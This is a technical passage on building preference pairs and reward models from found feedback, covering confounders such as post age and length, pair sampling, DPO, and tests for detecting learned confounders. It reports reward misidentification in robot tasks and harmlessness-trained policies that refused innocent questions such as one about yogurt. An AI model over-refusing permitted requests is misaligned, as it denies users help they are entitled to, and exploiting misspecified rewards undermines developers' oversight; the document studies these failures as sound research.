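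Some of each drop comes from the correction itself. The researchers repeated the correction after shuffling the spurious features among the texts, so that the features carried no information. The correction should then have had no effect, but it lowered the AUC by 0.008 for stories and 0.034 for press coverage. Estimation error therefore accounts for about 15% of the drop for stories and nearly three-quarters for press coverage.

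A linear correction can also miss curved relationships. This hardly mattered for stories, where removing the curved relationships as well lowered the AUC only from 0.737 to 0.735. In another test, researchers erased a feature from a model's internal representation of the text, a list of 4,096 numbers. A linear classifier could no longer detect the feature, but a small neural network still could, with an AUC of 0.96. Missed curved relationships are therefore less of a concern when a developer corrects the final score than when they try to remove a confounder from inside the model.

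AUC should drop after correction even if the models judge quality as well as before, because the upvotes used for testing still reflect the confounders that the models no longer use. But part of the drop may come from losing real information about quality. Spangher and colleagues point out that a longer story can also be a better one, and they treat the corrected figures as lower bounds.

### When matching is safer

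Residualisation can make correct scores less accurate. Suppose that a story's score measures quality perfectly, and that quality and length have a correlation of 0.6 only because good writers tend to finish longer stories. Subtracting the part of the score that length predicts removes 36% of the score's variance, and the corrected score has a correlation of only 0.8 with quality. It ranks the better of two random stories higher about 80% of the time, while the original score always does.

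Pairing stories of equal length would have kept every label correct, although the pairs would contain no evidence about whether longer stories are better. Matching is therefore safer when a confounder is closely tied to quality and nobody knows how much of the connection is real.

Matching also requires less knowledge of how a confounder affects scores. Correcting for the time of posting on Reddit would require an accurate curve of score against time for every forum and season, but comparing two posts made 30 seconds apart requires no curve. Matching has the same advantage when a confounder's effect varies by topic, as the effect of a paper's age on its citations does, provided the pairs match on both the confounder and the topic.

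Adjustment works better than matching when close matches are rare or when the reward model must compare items across strata. It works best for accurately recorded confounders that have little to do with quality, such as the hour of posting. The data must also contain good and bad items at every level of the confounder, because otherwise the correction is an extrapolation.

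## Which of the possible pairs should be sampled?

Matching usually leaves far more permitted pairs than a developer wants to train on. In the earlier example, ten thousand posts in a hundred strata allowed 495,000 pairs. To choose among them, most developers look first at the score gap.

### What a minimum score gap changes

If one post has 41 votes and another has 40, a single voter decided the label. Requiring a minimum gap removes such pairs, so luck decides fewer labels. But the gap reflects differences in exposure as well as quality. In the worked example of posts on one topic, exposure differences were twice as large as quality differences and so had four times the variance. On average, exposure therefore accounts for four-fifths of a gap of any size.

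The table shows the effect of keeping only the largest gaps. In the matched pairs, exposure differences are half as large as quality differences.

| Pairs kept | Random pairs: label agrees with quality | Random pairs: label agrees with exposure | Matched pairs: label agrees with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | 85% | 85% |
| Half with the largest gaps | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| Tenth with the largest gaps | 84% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

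A higher threshold makes the labels more accurate, but in random pairs it also makes exposure an almost perfect predictor of the label. If a reward model can detect exposure in the text, training therefore still favors using it as much as before. Matching alone gives labels about as accurate as those from the top tenth of random pairs.

The second column also shows how large gaps inflate test accuracy. A model that judged quality perfectly would match 65% of the labels on all random pairs and 84% on the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps. So accuracy figures from test sets with different minimum gaps, such as those for Scientific Judge, are hard to compare.

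A minimum gap also changes how often each item appears. Suppose a hundred posts have scores of 1 to 100 and the minimum gap is 50. The top post can be paired with 50 others, but the posts that score 50 and 51 have only one possible partner each. The reward model then learns mostly from very good and very bad posts. But in best-of-N sampling, it is used to choose among the best few answers, which are often close in quality.

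High thresholds leave much less data. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum gap from one point to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. A larger share of the preferred answers also came from a stronger "teacher" model. A threshold can therefore strengthen a confounder, because the teacher's style becomes a better predictor of which answer is preferred.

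Thresholds are most useful if noisy labels do a lot of harm. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested how much harm they do by swapping the winner and loser in a random 30% of training pairs. Across four datasets and four base models, the reward models kept 79–95% of their best accuracy. At 79%, a model that had been right 70% of the time would fall to 55%, close to guessing, but most of the losses were much smaller. The models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as expected if random errors shrink reward differences without reversing them. For a reward model with plenty of data, removing noise may therefore matter less than removing a confounder.

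### Ties and contested pairs

People who build reward models often drop tied pairs because they have no winner. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI-written hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers, then turned the ratings into pairs. They found that dropping ties raised their reward model's accuracy. But their test pairs contained no ties either, so the test couldn't measure what the model might have learned from ties.

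Ties can train a reward model to ignore irrelevant features. If two answers differ only in formatting and judges rate them equally, a tie trains the model to give both the same reward, as in Crome. Without such pairs, a preference for bullet points learned elsewhere can survive. The ties that Liu and colleagues added in RRM made little difference, but they were between off-topic answers, which provide much coarser information about what to ignore.

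Dropping every pair on which judges disagree would remove a large part of many datasets. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, reports that its annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Bao and colleagues found that independent reviewers of 26,731 scientific conference submissions agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time.

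Some disagreements come from carelessness, but others come from real trade-offs, such as when one answer is more truthful and the other follows the instructions better. The experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed that only pairs like this reveal how much each feature counts. Because the two advantages partly cancel, these pairs tend to have small score gaps, and a high threshold on the gap removes many of them.

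A builder can keep close pairs and still make use of the gap. Bao and colleagues added it to the Bradley-Terry loss, much as Meta had done for Llama 2:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − λ × score gap)

A larger λ requires a larger reward difference for pairs with a larger gap. The best value of λ was 1 for biology and social science, 0.1 for chemistry and 0 for medicine, so using the size of the gap helped in the first three fields but not in medicine.

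### Ten items give 45 pairs but not 45 independent facts

Suppose a builder ranks ten posts by votes and makes all 45 possible pairs. If post A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, so the third label adds no information. In the same way, the nine comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply the other 36. Ten posts can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, while 45 independent labels would have about 35 trillion possible combinations.

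Pairs that share a post also share errors. If a post went viral by luck, all nine of its pairs may have the wrong label, and the model can't distinguish these errors from nine independent ones.

Bao and colleagues ran into this problem with their ratings. Each scientist rated five hypotheses, which gives up to ten pairs. When they included pairs that other pairs already implied, accuracy was near 90% on the training pairs but below 60% on the test pairs. They then kept only the four pairs of neighbours in each scientist's ranking. Training and test accuracy then stayed close, and a version for biology reached 62–69% on the test pairs, depending on the quality being rated.

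The likely cause is repetition, which lets the model memorise which hypotheses usually win. Each hypothesis appears four times per pass through the data with all ten pairs, but 1.6 times on average with just the neighbouring pairs. However, switching to neighbouring pairs also removed more than half of the training data, including the pairs with the largest rating gaps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reusing hypotheses across pairs.

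OpenAI kept every pair when it trained InstructGPT's reward model. When the pairs were shuffled, each of nine answers to a prompt could affect up to eight separate updates, and the model overfitted in a single pass over the data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI instead put all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaged the loss over them, so that the model processed each answer once and made one update based on all its comparisons. This improved accuracy on held-out data and saved computation, since nine answers required nine passes through the model instead of one for each of the 36 pairs.

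Averaging the loss within each prompt also stops prompts with many answers from dominating, as Lambert points out. Without it, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as one with four. The same method should work for votes. A builder could take ten posts from a stratum, score each one once, and average the loss over their 45 pairs.

### Caps and test splits

A simpler remedy is to limit how often an item can appear. For their model that compares conference papers, Zheng and colleagues used each paper in at most one training pair and required a gap of at least 1.5 points between the two papers' average review scores. With the same cap, the ten thousand posts in the earlier example would yield 5,000 pairs instead of 495,000. The loss of information would be much smaller than the drop in pairs, because all the posts can still appear.

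Caps are especially useful alongside a minimum gap, which otherwise makes the most extreme items appear repeatedly. A cap per author, like the limit of 50 pairs in the Twitter study by Tan and colleagues, stops a few prolific people from dominating the dataset. It doesn't remove the effect of fame, since famous authors can still win most of their remaining pairs.

A dataset builder should split the items into training and test sets before pairing them, and make pairs only within each set. If the builder makes all the pairs first and then splits them at random, post A may beat post B in a training pair and post C in a test pair. The model can then get the test pair right because it has memorized A. When the items are answers to prompts, all the answers to one prompt should go in the same set.

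What else to hold out depends on how the model will be used. When OpenAI evaluated InstructGPT on customer prompts, it used only prompts from customers who had supplied no training data. It also tested whether reward models could predict the choices of annotators whose labels were not in the training data. The models predicted these choices correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for annotators in the training data, so most of what they had learned applied to other annotators. Zheng and colleagues trained on older papers and tested only on papers from 2025, since a model for judging new papers has to work on research published after its training data.

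A test is also less precise when its pairs reuse the same items. If 5,000 test pairs come from only 200 papers, one misjudged paper can cause dozens of errors. The margin of error should therefore account for the number of papers as well as the number of pairs.

### Are close pairs or clear ones more informative?

When each label costs money, a developer wants the pairs that teach the most. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derived what makes a pair informative if people follow the Bradley-Terry model. For a reward that depends on a single feature, the result simplifies to

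information = p × (1 − p) × (difference in the feature)²

Here p is the chance that one answer beats the other. The term p × (1 − p) is largest when p is 50%, because the outcome is then hardest to predict. But two answers with the same value of the feature reveal nothing about its weight. The table assumes that each unit of the feature adds 1 to the reward:

| Difference in the feature | Chance that the better answer wins | p × (1 − p) | Information |
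|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.007 | 0.17 |

The most informative pair has a winner that is fairly clear but not obvious. When quality depends on several features, two answers can be equally good but very different, for example when one is truthful and the other follows instructions. Feng and colleagues recommend sampling pairs like this, which are similar in quality but differ greatly in the features the model can learn from.

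The formula assumes that all the noise comes from Bradley-Terry choices. Votes also depend on luck and exposure, which can easily decide a close pair, so the best gap for found feedback is probably larger than the one the formula gives. The formula doesn't account for confounding either. A pair can be very informative about the combined effect of quality and length without helping to separate their effects.

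### Results for reward models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing two answers to each prompt from a pool written by 30 language models. It used the resulting pairs to train reward models and, separately, to train chatbots directly. The simplest methods chose a random pair, the best and worst answers, or the best of four answers and one of the other three (UltraFeedback's rule). Another method always paired an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model and treated the large model's answer as better.

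The researchers' own methods choose pairs during data collection. A group of small neural networks predicts each answer's reward, and the spread of their predictions indicates how uncertain the reward is. One method, DeltaUCB, picks the two answers that could plausibly differ most in quality. A large language model then judges the pair, and the researchers update the reward predictions before choosing the next batch.

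The two new methods matched or beat the simpler ones with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. Both look for pairs with a large quality gap. Pairing the best answer with the worst also gives a large gap, but it did not produce a good dataset, even though it required judging all 30 answers to each prompt. One possible reason is that the best and worst answers tend to come from the same few models. One of the new methods draws its reward estimates partly at random, which makes its pairs more varied.

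Always pairing an answer from a large model with one from a small model worked well for direct training but not for reward models. The reward models may have learned to recognise the large Qwen model's style, which helps little when comparing two answers from other models.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also reports gains from active selection, in which an algorithm chooses which pairs to label based on what the model has learned so far. Its method consistently outperformed existing methods in reward-model accuracy and best-of-N sampling.

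Choosing pairs whose answers differ in content takes less work but seems to help less. Shen, Sharma and Qin selected pairs whose texts had a cosine similarity below 0.8 and compared them with the same number of random pairs. The dissimilar pairs often helped a reward model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more. Two answers can use very different words and still differ little in features that matter to the judge.

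There is less evidence on the order of training, apart from NAIPv2's gain of about one point from starting with easier pairs.

### Results for direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss but defines an answer's reward as

r(answer) = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference model)

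The reference model is usually the policy before this training, and β controls how strongly training discourages the policy from moving away from it. The loss falls as the policy makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Since the policy and the reference model start identical, every reward is zero at first. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that every pair therefore starts with a weight of one-half, which shrinks as the policy learns to prefer the preferred answer. The score gap doesn't affect this initial weight, so any benefit of large gaps must come from the labels and texts themselves.

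Choosing pairs with a large score gap can substantially improve the trained model. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap and used DPO to train one model on 5,000 pairs from each group. The larger the gap, the better the model did on AlpacaEval 2. But about half of all UltraFeedback pairs have a gap below 1 point, so a strict threshold would discard much of the dataset.

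Close pairs can do particular harm in DPO. When two answers are nearly identical, training can make both less probable, although it is meant to make the preferred one more probable. An ordinary reward model only scores text, so it can't fail in this way, and the harm from close pairs may not carry over to reward-model training.

Pang and colleagues found that training on easy pairs before hard ones worked better than a random order. After DPO on the pairs with larger gaps, they trained the model to imitate the preferred answers in the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5, which improved it further. Both answers in such a close pair may be good, so imitating one can help even if the comparison is unreliable.

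Developers also have to decide which models should write the answers. Answers from the current policy contain its current mistakes, while older answers may contain mistakes it no longer makes. But two answers from the same policy can be too similar for the reward model to learn much from comparing them. PILAF compromises by taking both answers from the current policy half the time. The other half, one answer comes from a version of the policy moved further from the reference model, and the other from a version moved closer to it.

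Feng and colleagues compared this with three other sources of answers in the second round of DPO training. The last column subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and higher is better:

| Where the two answers come from | Average reward | Drift from reference model | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
| Best and worst of eight from the current policy | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
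| One from the current policy, one from the reference model | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |

PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. It also did best when the policy wrote new answers at every step, but in that setting, pairing the current policy's answers with the reference model's did worst. Including answers from an older model therefore doesn't reliably help, at least with the modified loss used for that method. A reward model supplied all the labels according to the Bradley-Terry model, as PILAF's theory assumes, so PILAF's advantage might be smaller with human judges.

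Active selection has worked less well in DPO. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that first chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the largest predicted reward difference. The method did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. There was probably less to gain from choosing well because the candidates all came from the current policy, whereas Melikidze and colleagues could choose among 30 models of very different quality.

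Active selection did make training more stable for one model, Gemma-2B. With random pairs, some runs collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 or 12 points, depending on which of two reward models supplied the labels. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method and no model above 7 billion parameters, but random sampling is a simple baseline that any more elaborate method should have to beat.

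## How can one tell whether a reward model has learned the confounder?

Held-out pairs labelled by the same rule as the training pairs can't reveal a confounder. If old posts win in training because more people saw them, they win in the held-out pairs too.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example in the public code for LoRe, a method that adapts a reward model to individual users. A bug caused the code to store each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so brackets and quotation marks appeared around every rejected answer in the model's input. Accuracy on held-out pairs was about 98%. Fixing the bug lowered the accuracy to about 59%, no better than the general reward model that LoRe started from. The 98% was suspicious in itself because people comparing chatbot answers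 agree with one another far less often.

### Accurate reward models that produced bad policies

In the classic demonstration, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used three simulated robot tasks with a known true reward. They used that reward to label 52,326 pairs of recorded movements, then trained one policy with the reward learned from these labels and another with the true reward.

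| Task | Learned reward's test accuracy | Success rate, policy from learned reward | Success rate, policy from true reward | Learned reward given to each policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that the learned reward scored the worse policy above the better one in every task. The training algorithm had therefore optimized the reward it was given, and did not cause the poor performance.

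In the feeding task, the spoon almost always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so it gave its highest scores to a spoon that went past the mouth and behind the person's head. Few if any of the recorded movements went that far, so the test pairs couldn't reveal the error. Higher accuracy on validation pairs didn't reliably lead to better policies, as some models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5%.

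*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) later introduced six small tasks with planted misleading features. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops, so still water usually means the agent has reached the goal. Three of the four methods tested often learned to reward the misleading feature.

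For language models, a reward model's accuracy on test pairs is a good guide to how well it picks the best of several answers, but a poor guide to how well it works in reinforcement learning. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers (best-of-N sampling), and found a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy on their benchmark and the quality of the chosen answers. They also tested 17 reward models in reinforcement learning, where those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result for 12 simulated control tasks. A likely reason is that best-of-N sampling only selects from answers the policy already writes, while reinforcement learning can lead the policy to write text unlike anything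 in the test pairs.

### Predicting the label from one attribute

The easiest test is to train a small classifier on a single attribute, such as the difference between two posts' dates, and check how often it predicts the label. This doesn't involve the reward model. Hessel and colleagues did this with posting times and authors' histories. When there are more than two candidates, chance is below 50%. In *PIKA* (2025), the longest of five answers was preferred for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance.

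Punctuation and formatting are worth checking as well as date, author and length. In a control dataset from *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), 41% of the preferred answers contained an exclamation mark and none of the rejected ones did. A rule that picks the answer with an exclamation mark, and guesses when neither has one, would be right about 70% of the time. Benchmarks can have such flaws too. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that in RewardBench's mathematics questions, the preferred answer often puts its result in a box, while the rejected one puts it after a heading.

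These baselines show what a reward model could exploit, but not whether it does. A low figure isn't reassuring either, since Singhal and colleagues' reward models turned a slight preference for long answers in the pairs into a strong one. A more informative check is to split the held-out pairs by whether the attribute predicts the right winner. The table does this for the earlier forum example, in which exposure is independent of quality and varies twice as much:

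| What the reward model ranks by | Accuracy where the post with more exposure won (85% of pairs) | Accuracy where it lost (15%) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| Quality | 59% | 100% | 65% |
| Quality plus exposure | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that does much worse on pairs where the post with more exposure lost is relying on exposure. But a model that scores posts by adding exposure to quality passes this check. It would also pass a check on matched pairs, because the two posts have equal exposure and that part of their scores cancels.

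### Editing one attribute

One can detect such a model by changing the attribute in an item, leaving everything else alone, and scoring the item again:

edit response = r(edited item) − r(original item)

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, did this with presentation edits, such as adding a heading or turning the answer into a block quotation. A program can reverse these edits exactly, so the content stays the same. For one of the study's five training methods, the published figures imply that a presentation edit moved the reward by about 17% of the typical reward difference between two answers to a prompt. Edits to length, tone or agreement moved it by about 48% of that difference.

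The study also shows that one can learn little about these responses from accuracy. The researchers softened the training labels, giving the preferred answer a 90.5–99.5% probability of being better instead of 100%, and tried three ways of distributing these probabilities among the pairs. With Bradley-Terry training, accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original model's in all three cases, but the average response to edits of length, tone and agreement fell by 3.7% to 10.2% of the typical reward difference.

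A smaller response to an edit may only mean that all the rewards have shrunk. Halving every reward halves the response to every edit without changing which answer scores higher. When Lin and colleagues allowed for this, the Bradley-Terry models showed no clear improvement. Of the six combinations they checked, only one responded clearly less to both kinds of edit, and it used a different training method.

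Nobody judged the edited answers, so a change in the reward model's score isn't necessarily a mistake. For example, adding a heading can make a long answer easier to read. The study also averaged the size of the score changes and ignored their direction. A developer looking for a confounder should record the direction, because a model that favours old posts would be expected to lower its score when an edit makes a post sound newer. A neutral edit is also useful for comparison, since rewriting can introduce other changes to the text.

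### Pairs in which the confounder points against quality

RM-Bench, a benchmark from 2024, tests for a preference for length and formatting. Each question has a correct and an incorrect answer, both written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. This gives nine pairs per question. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three Easy pairs, both answers have the same style in the three Normal pairs, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in the three Hard pairs.

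| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted pairs | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| Best Skywork-Reward-V2 model | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The first two rows come from *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). With ordinary training, the model did worse than guessing on the Hard pairs. The researchers then estimated how each training pair affected the loss on each group of test pairs, reweighted the training pairs, and trained again. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard, fell by 14.0 on Easy and hardly changed on Normal. The new weights reduced the model's preference for elaborate style without making it better at recognising correct answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which used a far larger and carefully filtered set of pairs, shows that a model can do well on all three groups.

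The Hard score alone can mislead, because a model can improve it by penalising length. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes models that do badly on Easy for this reason, although their Hard scores are not among the worst. The gap between Easy and Hard is a better measure of bias. But a reward model shouldn't always ignore style. In *RMGAP* (2026), the answers differ only in style and the right choice depends on what the user prefers, so a model that ignored style could only guess. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly in 70% of pairs.

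RewardBench 2 is a broader test with 1,865 prompts. Each usually comes with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which makes it less likely that a model has seen them in training. The best model in the original paper scored 84.1%, and *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 85.0%. One part asks questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where the reward gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. This can expose arbitrary preferences, but most of the benchmark doesn't isolate any particular confounder, so a high score doesn't rule out a specific bias. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) makes this point in its title.

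### Training on someone else's labels

If a reward model has learned one person's taste, it should predict that person's choices better than a model trained on someone else's. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with research ideas. Two PhD students and three language models each rated the same 2,000 ideas, and the researchers trained a separate reward model on each set of ratings.

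| Whose choices the models predict | Trained on the same judge's ratings | Best model trained on another judge's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| PhD student 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% (PhD student 2) |
| PhD student 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% (PhD student 1) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.4% | 76.8% (Haiku) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.9% | 91.3% (Haiku) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 90.7% (Gemini) |

The judge's own ratings always worked best, but often by very little. Most of what each model learned therefore also predicts another judge's choices. This could be quality or a confounder that sways both judges, such as polished wording, and this comparison can't distinguish the two. The small advantages may also be slightly overstated, because Gu and colleagues decided when to stop training each model based on its accuracy on the same 80 requests they used for the comparison.

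Eldagla and colleagues made a similar comparison on two collections of ordinary chatbot preferences and found no benefit from using a user's own labels. This result is much more informative because they also checked that their method could detect a benefit. On artificial data with individual tastes built in, using a user's own labels instead of another user's raised accuracy by 40 percentage points.

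### Swapping the order

A generative judge that reads both items may favour whichever comes first. One can test for this by showing the judge every pair in both orders, as Tong and colleagues did with Scientific Judge. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time across both orders but changes its verdict on 20% of pairs when the items are swapped. It is right in only one order on those pairs, so it is right in both orders on 60% of all pairs. Before training, one small model in Tong and colleagues' study did worse than guessing when a pair counted as correct only if the model was right in both orders.

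Randomising the order, as Gu and colleagues did when comparing versions of their system, stops position from favouring either side but doesn't show how much position affects the judge's choice. Swapping the order doesn't detect other confounders, because a judge that always picks the older post will pick the same post both times.

### Optimising against the reward

The most realistic test is to use the reward model for its intended purpose and have an independent evaluator judge the results. The policies being compared should differ only in their reward model. In *EnGRICH*, four policies had the same starting model, prompts and settings, and the evaluators were independent of the reward models.

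*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that policies trained mainly for harmlessness began to refuse innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a separate reward model penalized them. The first model had probably learned to reward refusals in general, rather than only refusals of harmful requests.

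Gu and colleagues used their reward models to train policies that propose research ideas, and subtracted penalties for faults such as unsupported claims. The two PhD students preferred their own policy's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons, which could easily be chance. Terra's comparisons of the full system with reduced versions are more informative. The policy won only 7 of 76 comparisons against the full system without the quality penalties, and 25 without the reward model. Although the reward model predicted 77% of Terra's choices, training on it did less to produce ideas Terra liked than the general quality penalties did.

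A bad policy doesn't prove that the reward model learned a confounder. Malik and colleagues found that results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models. One can check the reward model directly, as Tien and colleagues did, by using it to score some good outputs. If it ranks them below the policy's bad ones, the reward model is at fault. Good ratings for the policy can also mislead, because the judges may share the reward model's biases, especially if they are language models.

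### A test plan for forum votes

Suppose a developer has trained a reward model on votes from the home-computing forum. Each pair contains two posts on the same topic, written up to a year apart, and the developer worries that the model favours old posts.

| Test | Procedure | Result that counts against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Date alone | Split the held-out pairs by whether the older post won | Accuracy is much lower where the newer post won |
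| Edits | Replace outdated software names with current ones in 200 posts, and swap equally old names in another 200 | The reward falls after the first edit but not after the second |
| Opposed pairs | Have experts compare posts with votes, dates and authors hidden, until they have preferred the newer post in 200 pairs and the older in 200 | Accuracy is clearly lower where the newer post is better |
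| Other labels | Train the same base model to predict which post had more views | It predicts votes about as well as the original model does |
| Optimisation | Generate 16 answers to each of 200 new questions, and have experts compare the highest-scoring answer with a random one | Experts choose the highest-scoring answer no more than half the time |

If the reward model reads both posts together, the developer should run every comparison in both orders. Experts should also check that the edited posts are still correct, since advice about an old program may be wrong for a new one. With 200 pairs in each group, chance can produce a gap of about 10 percentage points between the two accuracies in the third test, so a smaller gap would be weak evidence either way.

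The edits and the opposed pairs provide the most direct evidence. If the reward falls when posts are edited to sound newer, and the model often rejects newer posts that experts prefer, then it has learned to use age, even if its held-out accuracy is high. A failure in the date test alone could have another cause, such as newer posts being preferred mostly by narrow margins. A failure in the last test could come from any fault in the reward, so the developer should also check whether the highest-scoring answers mention outdated software more often than the random ones.

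The developer should decide what counts as failure before seeing the results and keep some of the expert comparisons for a final test. Wang and colleagues chose their training weights using losses on RM-Bench, so their model's gain on that benchmark is weaker evidence than a gain on a separate test would be. The same model's accuracy fell by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2.
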